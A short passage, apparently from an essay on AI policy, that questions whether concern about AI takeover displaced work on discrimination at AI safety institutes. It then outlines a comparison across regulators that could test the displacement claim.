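Both cases look like displacement, but the timing doesn't show that fear of takeover was the cause. That fear is even less likely to have caused the similar change at the American institute, because President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, as the Los Angeles Times notes.

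Researchers could test the institutional version of the claim by comparing similar public bodies over time. Suppose several regulators each had a team working on discrimination, and some of the regulators later took on catastrophic risks as well. If the discrimination teams shrank only in those regulators, that would be good evidence of displacement. If the teams shrank in all the regulators, the cause would more likely be a budget cut or a change of government.
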